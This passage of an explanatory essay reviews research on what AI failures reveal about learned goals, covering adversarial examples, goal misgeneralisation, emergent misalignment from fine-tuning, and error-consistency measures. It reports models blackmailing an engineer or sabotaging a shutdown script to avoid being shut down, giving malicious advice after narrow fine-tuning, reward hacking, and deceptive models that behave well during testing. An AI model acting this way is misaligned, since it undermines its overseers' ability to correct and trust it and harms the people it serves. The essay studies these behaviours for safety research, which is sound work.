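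As in the linear explanation, many small contributions add up. But the superposition explanation also predicts that removing the overlaps should remove the vulnerability.

### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using toy models whose features they knew in advance. Each model had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct all 100. They measured an attack's damage by how much worse it made the reconstruction.

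First they changed the amount of superposition. A model packs in more features when each one is active less often, so they trained 30 models on data that varied in how often features were active. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where the models arranged their features in opposite pairs. This intervention doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition, because it also changes the data being attacked.

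The second intervention worked in the opposite direction, from robustness to superposition, and avoided that problem. Adversarial training on data where features were active equally often made the models more robust and reduced superposition. In the pair of models examined most closely, the non-robust model had about twice the average interference of the robust one. But the robust models were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

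Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they could only test how making the model more robust affects superposition, not the reverse. They compared versions given different strengths of adversarial training. Because they couldn't measure superposition directly, they trained sparse autoencoders on each version's activity and measured how well these could reconstruct it. Reconstruction was better for the more robust versions, which would make sense if their features overlapped less.

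Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation for this, but one candidate is that activity that varies along fewer directions is easier to reconstruct, whether or not its features overlap less. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also objects that nobody has tested the alternatives. It adds that Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated the number of features differently, found that this number can rise as a network becomes more robust. The ResNet18 result is therefore weak support for a causal role in real networks, and most of the evidence comes from the toy models.

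Elimadi (2026) repeated the second intervention in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* and tried to connect it with fragile patterns. The toy data contained 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for the fragile patterns. Adversarial training made the models drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested, while ordinary training at two of those settings dropped none. This fits the idea that robust models have less superposition because they give up fragile patterns.

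The test was easy, though. The strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and the size of the attack depended on the size of the whole input. An attack could therefore change the input by roughly 1, while no weak feature ever exceeded 0.2. Attacks could overwhelm the weak features so easily that any model would benefit from ignoring them. Elimadi also chose the four settings from the range where adversarial training was already known to drop more features.

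### Predicting the attack

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) asked whether the overlaps could predict an attack in detail. Their toy networks received evidence for several classes and had to name the class with the most evidence, after compressing the input through a layer with fewer units than classes. For an attack that turns class j into class k, the best change to the input is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to score the two classes. Evidence for a third class should change too, in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with wₖ − wⱼ.

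They compared this prediction with attacks found by an ordinary step-by-step search. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears, because these networks are linear, and a search that follows the slope should end up near the best direction regardless of what makes the network vulnerable.

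Their controls are better evidence. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, the networks learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. An attack succeeded only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one, which the team could recalculate from the input. In another control, they kept the number of units fixed and added classes, and the networks became less robust.

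They also offered an explanation for why attacks transfer. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting points arranged their features differently, and an attack on one fooled another only 5% of the time. Correlations between pairs of classes raised the rate to 33%. Correlations across all the classes made the networks arrange their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred. This is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' view that networks share weaknesses because they learn from similar data, and adds a mechanism for it.

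The evidence from realistic classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, and tested whether overlaps between the class directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of uninvolved classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Part of this difference may be an artifact of the layer's size, because an attack that has to push towards the target class has few other directions to move in when there are only two dimensions.

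*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the classifiers' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. If overlaps in that layer were the main cause of the low robustness, widening it should have helped. The cause may be overlaps in earlier layers or something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

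### Whether successes could have shown the same

The networks scored well on ordinary tests, so test scores would not have led anyone to adversarial examples, and in that sense the failure was indispensable. But all three explanations predict that adversarial examples exist, and each offers a reason why they transfer between networks, so these facts barely favour one explanation over another. The explanations predicted different results only once researchers changed the labels, the attacks or the networks.

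Several of the most informative results were successes. The evidence for fragile patterns came from a network that was trained on apparently mislabelled images and still classified normal ones correctly. The clearest evidence for superposition came from a set of networks that withstood every attack.

A success can also reveal useful patterns that are invisible to people, with no adversarial example involved. In a comment on the 2019 paper, Hendrycks and Gilmer described models that learned to classify images from their high-frequency component alone, the fine detail left after removing broad shapes and shading, which can look meaningless to a person. Their result shows that the patterns exist and are useful, but not that a network would learn them when visible patterns are also available. The experiment with fixed wrong labels shows that a network does, but it needed adversarial examples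 to separate the two kinds of pattern.

Training rewarded accuracy on ordinary images, and the fragile patterns improve that accuracy, so these errors are not evidence that the classifiers pursued something other than their training goal. Misclassifying an altered image counts as a failure because people expect two images that look the same to get the same label, which ordinary training didn't require.

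## Systems that learned something other than what was intended

Some systems fail by competently doing something their designers didn't want. These failures are more likely to provide evidence about a learned objective than a classifier's mislabeling of an altered photograph, because the classifier isn't doing anything else well.

The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall,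 so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward.

The team then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random reachable spot. The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, still avoiding hazards. This is **goal misgeneralisation**, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The team kept a separate count of runs in which the agent died or got stuck, which it treated as failures of capability.

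This would not have been clear from the score alone, which could be mistaken for a mediocre attempt at the intended task. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin on 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it on 55.50%, since an agent can run into a coin by accident. The replication found that the trained agent kept moving right past the coin, and suggests that it did slightly better than the baseline only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. The original experiment leaves a little more room for doubt, because its agent missed the coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one.

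Suppose an agent heading for the end of the level picks up the coin by accident on 56% of levels, and an agent heading for the coin gets it on 95% (the second figure is invented). One collected coin then favours the coin-seeking explanation by only 1.7 to 1, while one missed coin favours the end-seeking explanation by almost 9 to 1. A failure is much more informative here only because of where the coins lay. If every coin sat on a side platform that an end-seeking agent would reach on 5% of levels, a collected coin would favour coin-seeking by 19 to 1, and a missed coin would favour end-seeking by the same ratio.

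Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more of them helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that the coin doesn't have to move far. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. These agents can therefore learn to seek the coin, but the original training rewarded them equally for going to where the coin always was.

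A little variety in training isn't always enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese's position varying within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

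### Which goal the agent learned

The agent's failure to get the coin counts against the idea that it was heading for the coin, but doesn't show where it was heading instead. A tall wall also stood at the end of every training level, so the agent might have been heading for that. Langosco and colleagues tested this with levels whose end wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, which fits having learned to move right rather than to go to the wall.

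Their formal definition shows why they needed the extra test. If τ is the path an agent takes and R is a possible goal, then

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R).

This is the updating rule from the addition example applied to goals, where P(R) is how plausible the goal was beforehand. If two goals predict the same path, their likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing that path doesn't change the odds between them, however badly the agent scores. The team could do this calculation only in a small grid world where every reachable square was a possible goal. In larger environments, the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and it is hard to say how plausible each goal was beforehand.

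The agent might instead be trying to get as far as possible from its starting point, which in CoinRun also means moving right. A level that ran from right to left would distinguish that goal from "move right". Whether the agent has a goal at all is a separate question, since it might just have a habit of moving right and good reflexes.

The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic whose estimates of the reward still to come guided the actor's training. Those estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Researchers could learn this by comparing images with and without a coin, without seeing the agent fail. But the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was touching the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall, but it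 never stopped there.

Whether such behaviour is a failure can depend on a choice the designer never made explicit. In another maze, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where the red line was in the way. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things. Either way, the experiment shows that colour guided the agent more than shape.

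### Training on insecure code

A language model could have learned far more than an agent in CoinRun, whose possible goals are easy to list. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a particularly strange case. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This is called **emergent misalignment**, where "misaligned" means roughly that a model behaves harmfully and against its developers' intentions.

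According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in two comparison groups, one with answers containing secure code and one with insecure code framed as educational. The secure code result rules out fine-tuning on code as the cause. The educational result is more interesting because the code contained vulnerabilities and still did no broad damage. The effect seems to depend on whether writing the vulnerable code was reasonable in the circumstances.

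How often the effect appears depends on the model, the data and the test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found increases of 23.1 percentage points on a measure of deception, 19.5 on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, and 13.4 on its own alignment benchmark. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used Betley and colleagues' data and eight of their questions on two OpenAI models and two Chinese Qwen models, and alignment fell in all four. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an earlier study that found a rate of 0% in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code.

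The same work found that larger models were more susceptible, and that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60). A model with a strong sense of good conduct might also have a clearer opposite to turn into. But a model that starts near the top of the scale has more room to drop, which could explain at least part of the correlation.

Data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not. When a user wanted money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting.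 Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Expressing a desire for more power did not count by itself. This definition was narrower than Betley and colleagues' earlier one, under which more of the same answers would count as misaligned.

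The loss of safety training during fine-tuning can't fully explain the misalignment. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

### A persona inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for something that connected the bad answers in the training data to the general malice that resulted. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into 2.1 million features, and compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most on their test questions and added each one to the original model's activity, a method called steering. Ten stood out for producing misaligned answers. Subtracting any one of these from the misaligned models' activity made those models behave better.

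The strongest of these features was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse), especially those that tell the model to play a character. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text, some of them unpleasant. An unpleasant character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so training strengthens that character, including its other behaviour. A reinforcement learning experiment gave some independent support. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers. The model received only scores, with no bad answers to copy, but still became broadly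 misaligned. In its reasoning it sometimes adopted a "bad boy persona" or mentioned "AntiGPT".

Steering is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the search kept only features that produced misconduct, so it favoured those with sinister descriptions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classified the features that had changed most in several models, whose misalignment rates ranged from 16.67% to 35%. Most had no apparent connection with alignment and concerned things like the structure of the conversation. The rest changed in the same way in every model. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, and features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active.

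The models misbehaved in different ways depending on their training, so "the model became evil" is also too simple a description. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Steering a model with the toxic persona feature made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, which other features caused. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misconduct matched the effect of any single feature. This is hard to reconcile with a single learned objective behind all the behavior, and fits a mixture of roles better.

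A model that passes the test can still show the same warning sign. When Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad data, toxic persona activity rose substantially at only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The proportion needed to raise the score ranged from 25% for health advice to 75% for code. A model trained to cheat on coding problems also scored 0% on the main test, but its toxic persona feature was more active and separate tests found more deception.

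The researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already studied models that misbehaved. When they reran the first step of the search using only the fine-tuning data, with no test questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that had increased most. Someone would then have had to recognise them as dangerous. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the persona before any misaligned model existed and tested it by comparing interventions with random controls. So well-behaved models do contain evidence of the persona, but the failures gave researchers a reason to look for it.

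### How easily the misalignment goes away

The misalignment was much simpler to fix than to explain. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, with only one ambiguous answer remaining. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

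Neither repair required knowledge of persona features. By the end of training, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training in another domain seems to have suppressed the broad misconduct but left more of the original tendency to write insecure code.

A low score after such a repair is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model behaves well on the usual questions but badly when certain contexts trigger it. The remedies it tested included further training on helpful and harmless answers.

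### Training whose good effects spread

If a narrow set of bad answers can spoil a model's general conduct, good ones might improve it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They started from a failure in which Claude 4 and models from other companies had sometimes taken seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

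The blackmail had several possible causes. Claude's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have been a side effect of some other part of its training. Or the cause might have been a gap in the safety training, which consisted mostly of chats and hardly covered situations where the model uses tools to act on its own. In those situations, the model might fall back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

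Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the third cause was largely responsible, but they couldn't tell this from the blackmail alone. One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Another was that better safety data reduced the misconduct, and later reinforcement learning reduced it further instead of bringing it back.

They then compared ways of fixing it. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three kinds of scenario (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) after they trained Sonnet 4 on different data. A token is a word or part of a word.

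| Extra training data | Size | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advising users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

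The second row is perhaps the most surprising, because the rate fell by only about a third even though every example showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the test. In the third row, the AI made the same choice but explained it more fully. The quality of the explanations also mattered for the advice data. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

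The advice data also generalised best. Its chats involved no tools, and the user faced the dilemma, so they were very different from a scenario in which the AI itself could blackmail someone. The model trained on them still did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on imitations of the test. Those imitations improved test scores but did not reduce misconduct in the broader assessment. Even a perfect test score was therefore poor evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such imitations, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model without that training.

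A separate experiment used training data that contained no demonstrations. Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding descriptions of unused tools to chat-based safety training also helped, a change somewhat similar to moving the coin in some of the training levels. The training carried over less well to the model's view of itself. It still gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe.

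OpenAI has reported a similar result. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic situations and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered.

Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies models' internals, Lindsey said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experience of Kutasov and colleagues, whose first attempt barely worked even on scenarios like those in the training data. The advice chats were the best of many variants of the data they tried. Someone who read only about the best variant would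 overestimate how well alignment training usually generalises, much as Denrell's observer of surviving firms overestimates the returns to risk.

### Whether good and bad generalisation taught the same lesson

The results from training on insecure code and on refusals to blackmail both fit the idea that a model learns from an answer partly through what the answer implies about the character of whoever gives it. Providing insecure code implies little about character if someone needs it for teaching, and a refusal to blackmail implies more if it comes with reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also found that well-behaved answers had a stronger effect when the training placed them after an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve one's goals, which fits the same idea because good behaviour under that instruction is harder to explain as compliance.

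But bad behaviour seems to have spread more easily than good. Training on six thousand flawed programs changed GPT-4o's answers on unrelated subjects, while training on some ten thousand examples of good conduct hardly changed Sonnet 4's behaviour in very similar dilemmas. Wang and colleagues' quick repair of a model is evidence against this, though they only had to restore its recent behaviour. The experiments also used different models, and in one set researchers asked questions in a chat while in the other they let the model act, so we can't tell from them how large the difference is.

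So far, the failures also support the persona explanation much more directly than the successes do. Wang and colleagues changed particular features and saw misconduct appear or disappear. Kutasov and colleagues changed only the training data and the scenarios, and they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. The persona explanation may still cover both cases. Researchers could test this directly by measuring the same persona features before and after the advice training, then checking whether restoring their old levels brings the blackmail back.

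## Whether errors show a wrong goal or only noise

A failure can reveal a learned objective only if it is systematic, meaning that the system tends to fail in the same way when the situation recurs. Even before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in only a minority of Kutasov and colleagues' test runs. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the model was bent on preserving itself, depending on whether the transcript they read contained blackmail. The CoinRun agent's failures were better evidence of a goal, because it ran past the coin in the same direction on level after level.

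*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, proposes a way to measure how much of a model's error is consistent, as one would expect from a wrong goal, and how much changes from one attempt to the next.

### Splitting an error in two

Their method adapts the **bias-variance decomposition**, which statisticians usually apply to a set of models trained in slightly different ways. Hägele and colleagues instead took one finished model and gave it the same question many times. The software around a language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so the answers can differ. For each question,

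Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias² measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The team added up the variance over all the questions and divided it by the total error. They call the result "error-incoherence", but "variance share" is plainer.

Suppose a question has four options and A is right. We can write a choice of A as (1, 0, 0, 0), a choice of B as (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer, so A scores 0 and every other choice scores 1² + 1² = 2. A model that always picks B has an error of 2, all of it from bias, because its answer never varies. A model that picks at random is wrong three times in four, so its average error is 1.5. Its average answer is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which gives a bias² of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The other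 0.75 is variance, so the variance share is 0.5.

| Model's choices when A is right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| B 90% of the time, otherwise A | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| B 10% of the time, otherwise A | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last row shows a problem with the measure. This model makes only one kind of mistake, yet 90% of its error is variance. Whenever a model only ever gives one wrong answer to a question, its variance share on that question equals its accuracy. A high share can therefore mean either that the model's errors differ from each other or that the model rarely makes any. An agent that sabotaged one job in ten, always in the same way, would also get 0.9.

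### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which can write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (real software problems for an agent to fix) and safety questions, such as how the model feels about being switched off. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For SWE-bench, they ran each model 30 times on 500 problems and recorded which automated tests the resulting code passed. Their main results use a logarithmic measure of error, but they found the same general pattern with the squared measure.

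The team's clearest finding is that, on every kind of task, variance made up a larger share of the error in groups of questions the models reasoned about for longer. On SWE-bench, that share rose with the number of actions the agent took.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might have been responsible. To check, the team split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts had a much higher variance share, although the two halves were about equally accurate. But giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the share for every model except Sonnet 4.

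The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with model size, though the team calls that trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 did not.

Two other experiments seemed to give more support to the idea that abler systems are less coherent. In one, the team trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In the other, five people ranked AI models, animals, humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence,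 but the survey measured people's impressions rather than how the entities fail.

### Accidents or a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable goal. In a blog post about the work, they compared such failures to industrial accidents. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

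They made an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Bias can come from a gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, or from a gap between the training objective and what the developers wanted. The team believed the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which mostly have clear right answers. But they expect it to dominate where the training objective is poor, because a more capable model will pursue a bad objective more accurately. They therefore recommend relatively more work on badly specified goals and on **reward hacking**, in which a model earns a high training score in a way its developers didn't intend.

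The forecast drew objections almost immediately. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the LessWrong forum, RobertM argued that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday one. Under the technical definition, an extremely capable model with tiny errors counts as highly incoherent if nearly all of those errors are variance, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent.

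One of the study's authors replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The revised abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post but defended the research, saying that the measure is meant to capture the type of error and not how often errors happen. On this view, a high variance share would still be good news, because bad behaviour would be less likely to be consistent across copies of the model or over time. This holds for a model that scatters its errors over many different outcomes. It is less reassuring for the model in the last row of the table, which occasionally does one bad thing,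 and the variance share alone doesn't distinguish the two models.

RobertM also objected that bias can come from a lack of ability. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment had high bias because they couldn't follow the procedure, not because they had a different goal. If so, the faster fall in bias among larger networks may only reflect greater competence, and it is hard to forecast the goals of superintelligent systems from that. Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends in small systems have often held for much larger ones, and that such measurements are a better guide than thought experiments.

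They also disagreed about deceptive models. RobertM said the study basically assumes they don't exist. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. The tests would reveal that bias only if they included situations in which the model would act on its aim. A model that behaved well throughout testing and waited for a better opportunity would add nothing to the measured bias.

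### A share that rises as the model improves

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found a more technical problem in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They ran invented answers through the study's code, using its logarithmic measure of incoherence. A model that was right eight times in nine scored 1.000, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times in nine scored 0.125. A model that spread its answers evenly over three options scored 0.940, so it counted as less incoherent than the model that was right eight times in nine.

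For multiple-choice answers, the overall score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the question, divided by the number of wrong answers. In an invented example, two models answer ten questions 30 times each. The weaker model gives the same wrong answer every time on five questions, for 150 wrong answers. On each of the other five, it usually answers correctly but slips three times, which adds 15. Its score is about 15/165, or 9%. The stronger model always gets the first five right and slips only twice on each of the others. All ten of its errors are slips, so its score is 100%. That is eleven times the weaker model's score, even though the stronger model is more accurate on every question and changes its answer less often.

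Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of inconsistency to Hägele and colleagues' data, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. So the larger models were more consistent overall, even where variance made up a larger share of their error. That share can rise just because a model has stopped making consistent mistakes, so a rise is weak evidence that larger models are less consistent.

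This criticism is weaker against the finding about longer reasoning. The longer and shorter attempts at a question came from the same model and were about equally accurate, so a difference in accuracy can't easily explain the difference in variance share.

### Other explanations for the effect of length

In a LessWrong comment, Imran called the result trivial, arguing that harder tasks lead to more mistakes but give no reason to expect more consistent misalignment, so the share of error due to variance should rise. This assumes that ordinary mistakes are inconsistent, but a model can make the same mistake every time because it has learned something false, and the measure would count that as bias. The result could therefore have come out the other way, though it does little to distinguish a model that is confused from one that has a goal.

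Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule out every other cause either. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of a question's options, while a long argument could support any. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The test was also observational, since the models determined the length of each attempt. A model may write more when it's already unsure, in which case the uncertainty would cause both the length and the variation.

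Mistakes in the answer key could contribute to the difference between easy and hard questions. The analysis assumes the key is always correct. If the key is wrong and a model reliably gives the true answer, the measure counts its answers as pure bias. A strong model makes few real errors on easy questions, so mistakes in the key might account for a large share of its measured errors there.

Even if length does cause the variation, the variance share lumps together failures with different causes. An agent working on a long task might lose track of an early instruction, never look up a fact that would have warned it of a danger, or have all the relevant information but weigh it differently on different attempts. All three could show up as variance. Repeating the instruction just before the agent acts should fix the first problem but not the others, and prompting the agent to gather information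 first should help with the second. Someone trying to repair the agent needs to know which problem it has, and can't tell from the variance share alone.

### Newer models

The models that Hägele and colleagues tested were at the frontier in the summer of 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Graham and colleagues ran their own experiment on 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into groups that contradicted each other.

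Graham and colleagues used short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously good answer, such as whether it's fine to drive after four beers. They did this because a model can vary its answers without being confused, if the question is ambiguous or the model is indifferent. Ambiguity mattered in an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that this apparent self-preservation largely disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Indifference matters when a model must choose which of two countries' citizens to save, because it has to name one even if it has no preference. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to such a test, GPT-4o chose it every time.

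The 16 models rarely contradicted themselves, averaging the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question. Depending on the model, answers were fully consistent on 71% to 94% of the questions. These results don't show whether the finding about length holds for newer models, because the questions were short and most of the models that can reason at length had that ability switched off or set low. Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions may favour standard models, since companies train those models to answer such questions consistently.

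Narrowly fine-tuned models did far worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code gave answers equivalent to about 2.4 different positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave answers that fell into five incompatible identities, which again suggests a mixture of roles. However, its score on a school maths test also fell from 94% to 78%, so the training may have damaged it more generally.

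Another version had learned facts that together matched Hitler's biography, and its maths ability was unaffected. When asked who it was, it often answered as Hitler, which earlier work had taken as a sign that it had adopted his persona. But it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" Anyone who asked only the first question would have mistaken a tendency to bring up Hitler for a stable identity.

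### From one failure to a pattern

A single wrong answer provides almost no evidence about whether an error is systematic. Suppose a model picks B on a four-option question when A is right, and it either always gives the same wrong answer or guesses at random. If the fixed wrong answer was equally likely to be B, C or D, the probability of seeing B was one in three. Under guessing it was one in four, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.3 to 1 in favour of a systematic error. Each further B multiplies that ratio by four, so five in a row bring it to about 341 to 1. An occasional failure takes more runs to detect. If a model blackmails someone in one run in ten, ten runs have a 35% chance of containing no blackmail.

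Repeating a question can show that an error is systematic, but not that a goal is behind it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models about 100,000 variants of each of several easy maths problems and found that the failures clustered heavily. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. For example, it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In another problem, 86% of a Qwen model's errors came when a recipe's ratio contained a 1 for cups of water, which led it to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. Taking the majority answer from several attempts removed the random slips but left these systematic errors, which don't suggest that either model had a wrong goal.

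A wrong goal should instead connect failures that look different on the surface. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found something closer to this in language models playing poker. The errors had several causes, including poor estimates of the chance of winning and misuse of a rule for when to raise. In one hand, a model restated the rule correctly and had numbers that justified a raise, but didn't raise because the hand seemed marginal. Almost all the errors went in the same direction, whereas models that were just unable to compare the numbers should have erred about equally in both. The pattern could still come from a habit of hedging rather than a goal. Researchers might be able to distinguish the two by telling a model to apply the rule mechanically, which should reduce the effect of a mere habit.

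## Wrong answers on easy tasks, and what was wrongly concluded from them

Consistent errors can come from the task a model originally learned, not only from a wrong goal. One group of researchers used that task to predict which easy problems language models would get wrong. Their work is the strongest case for learning from capability failures, partly because they made their predictions before testing the models.

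### Predicting the errors

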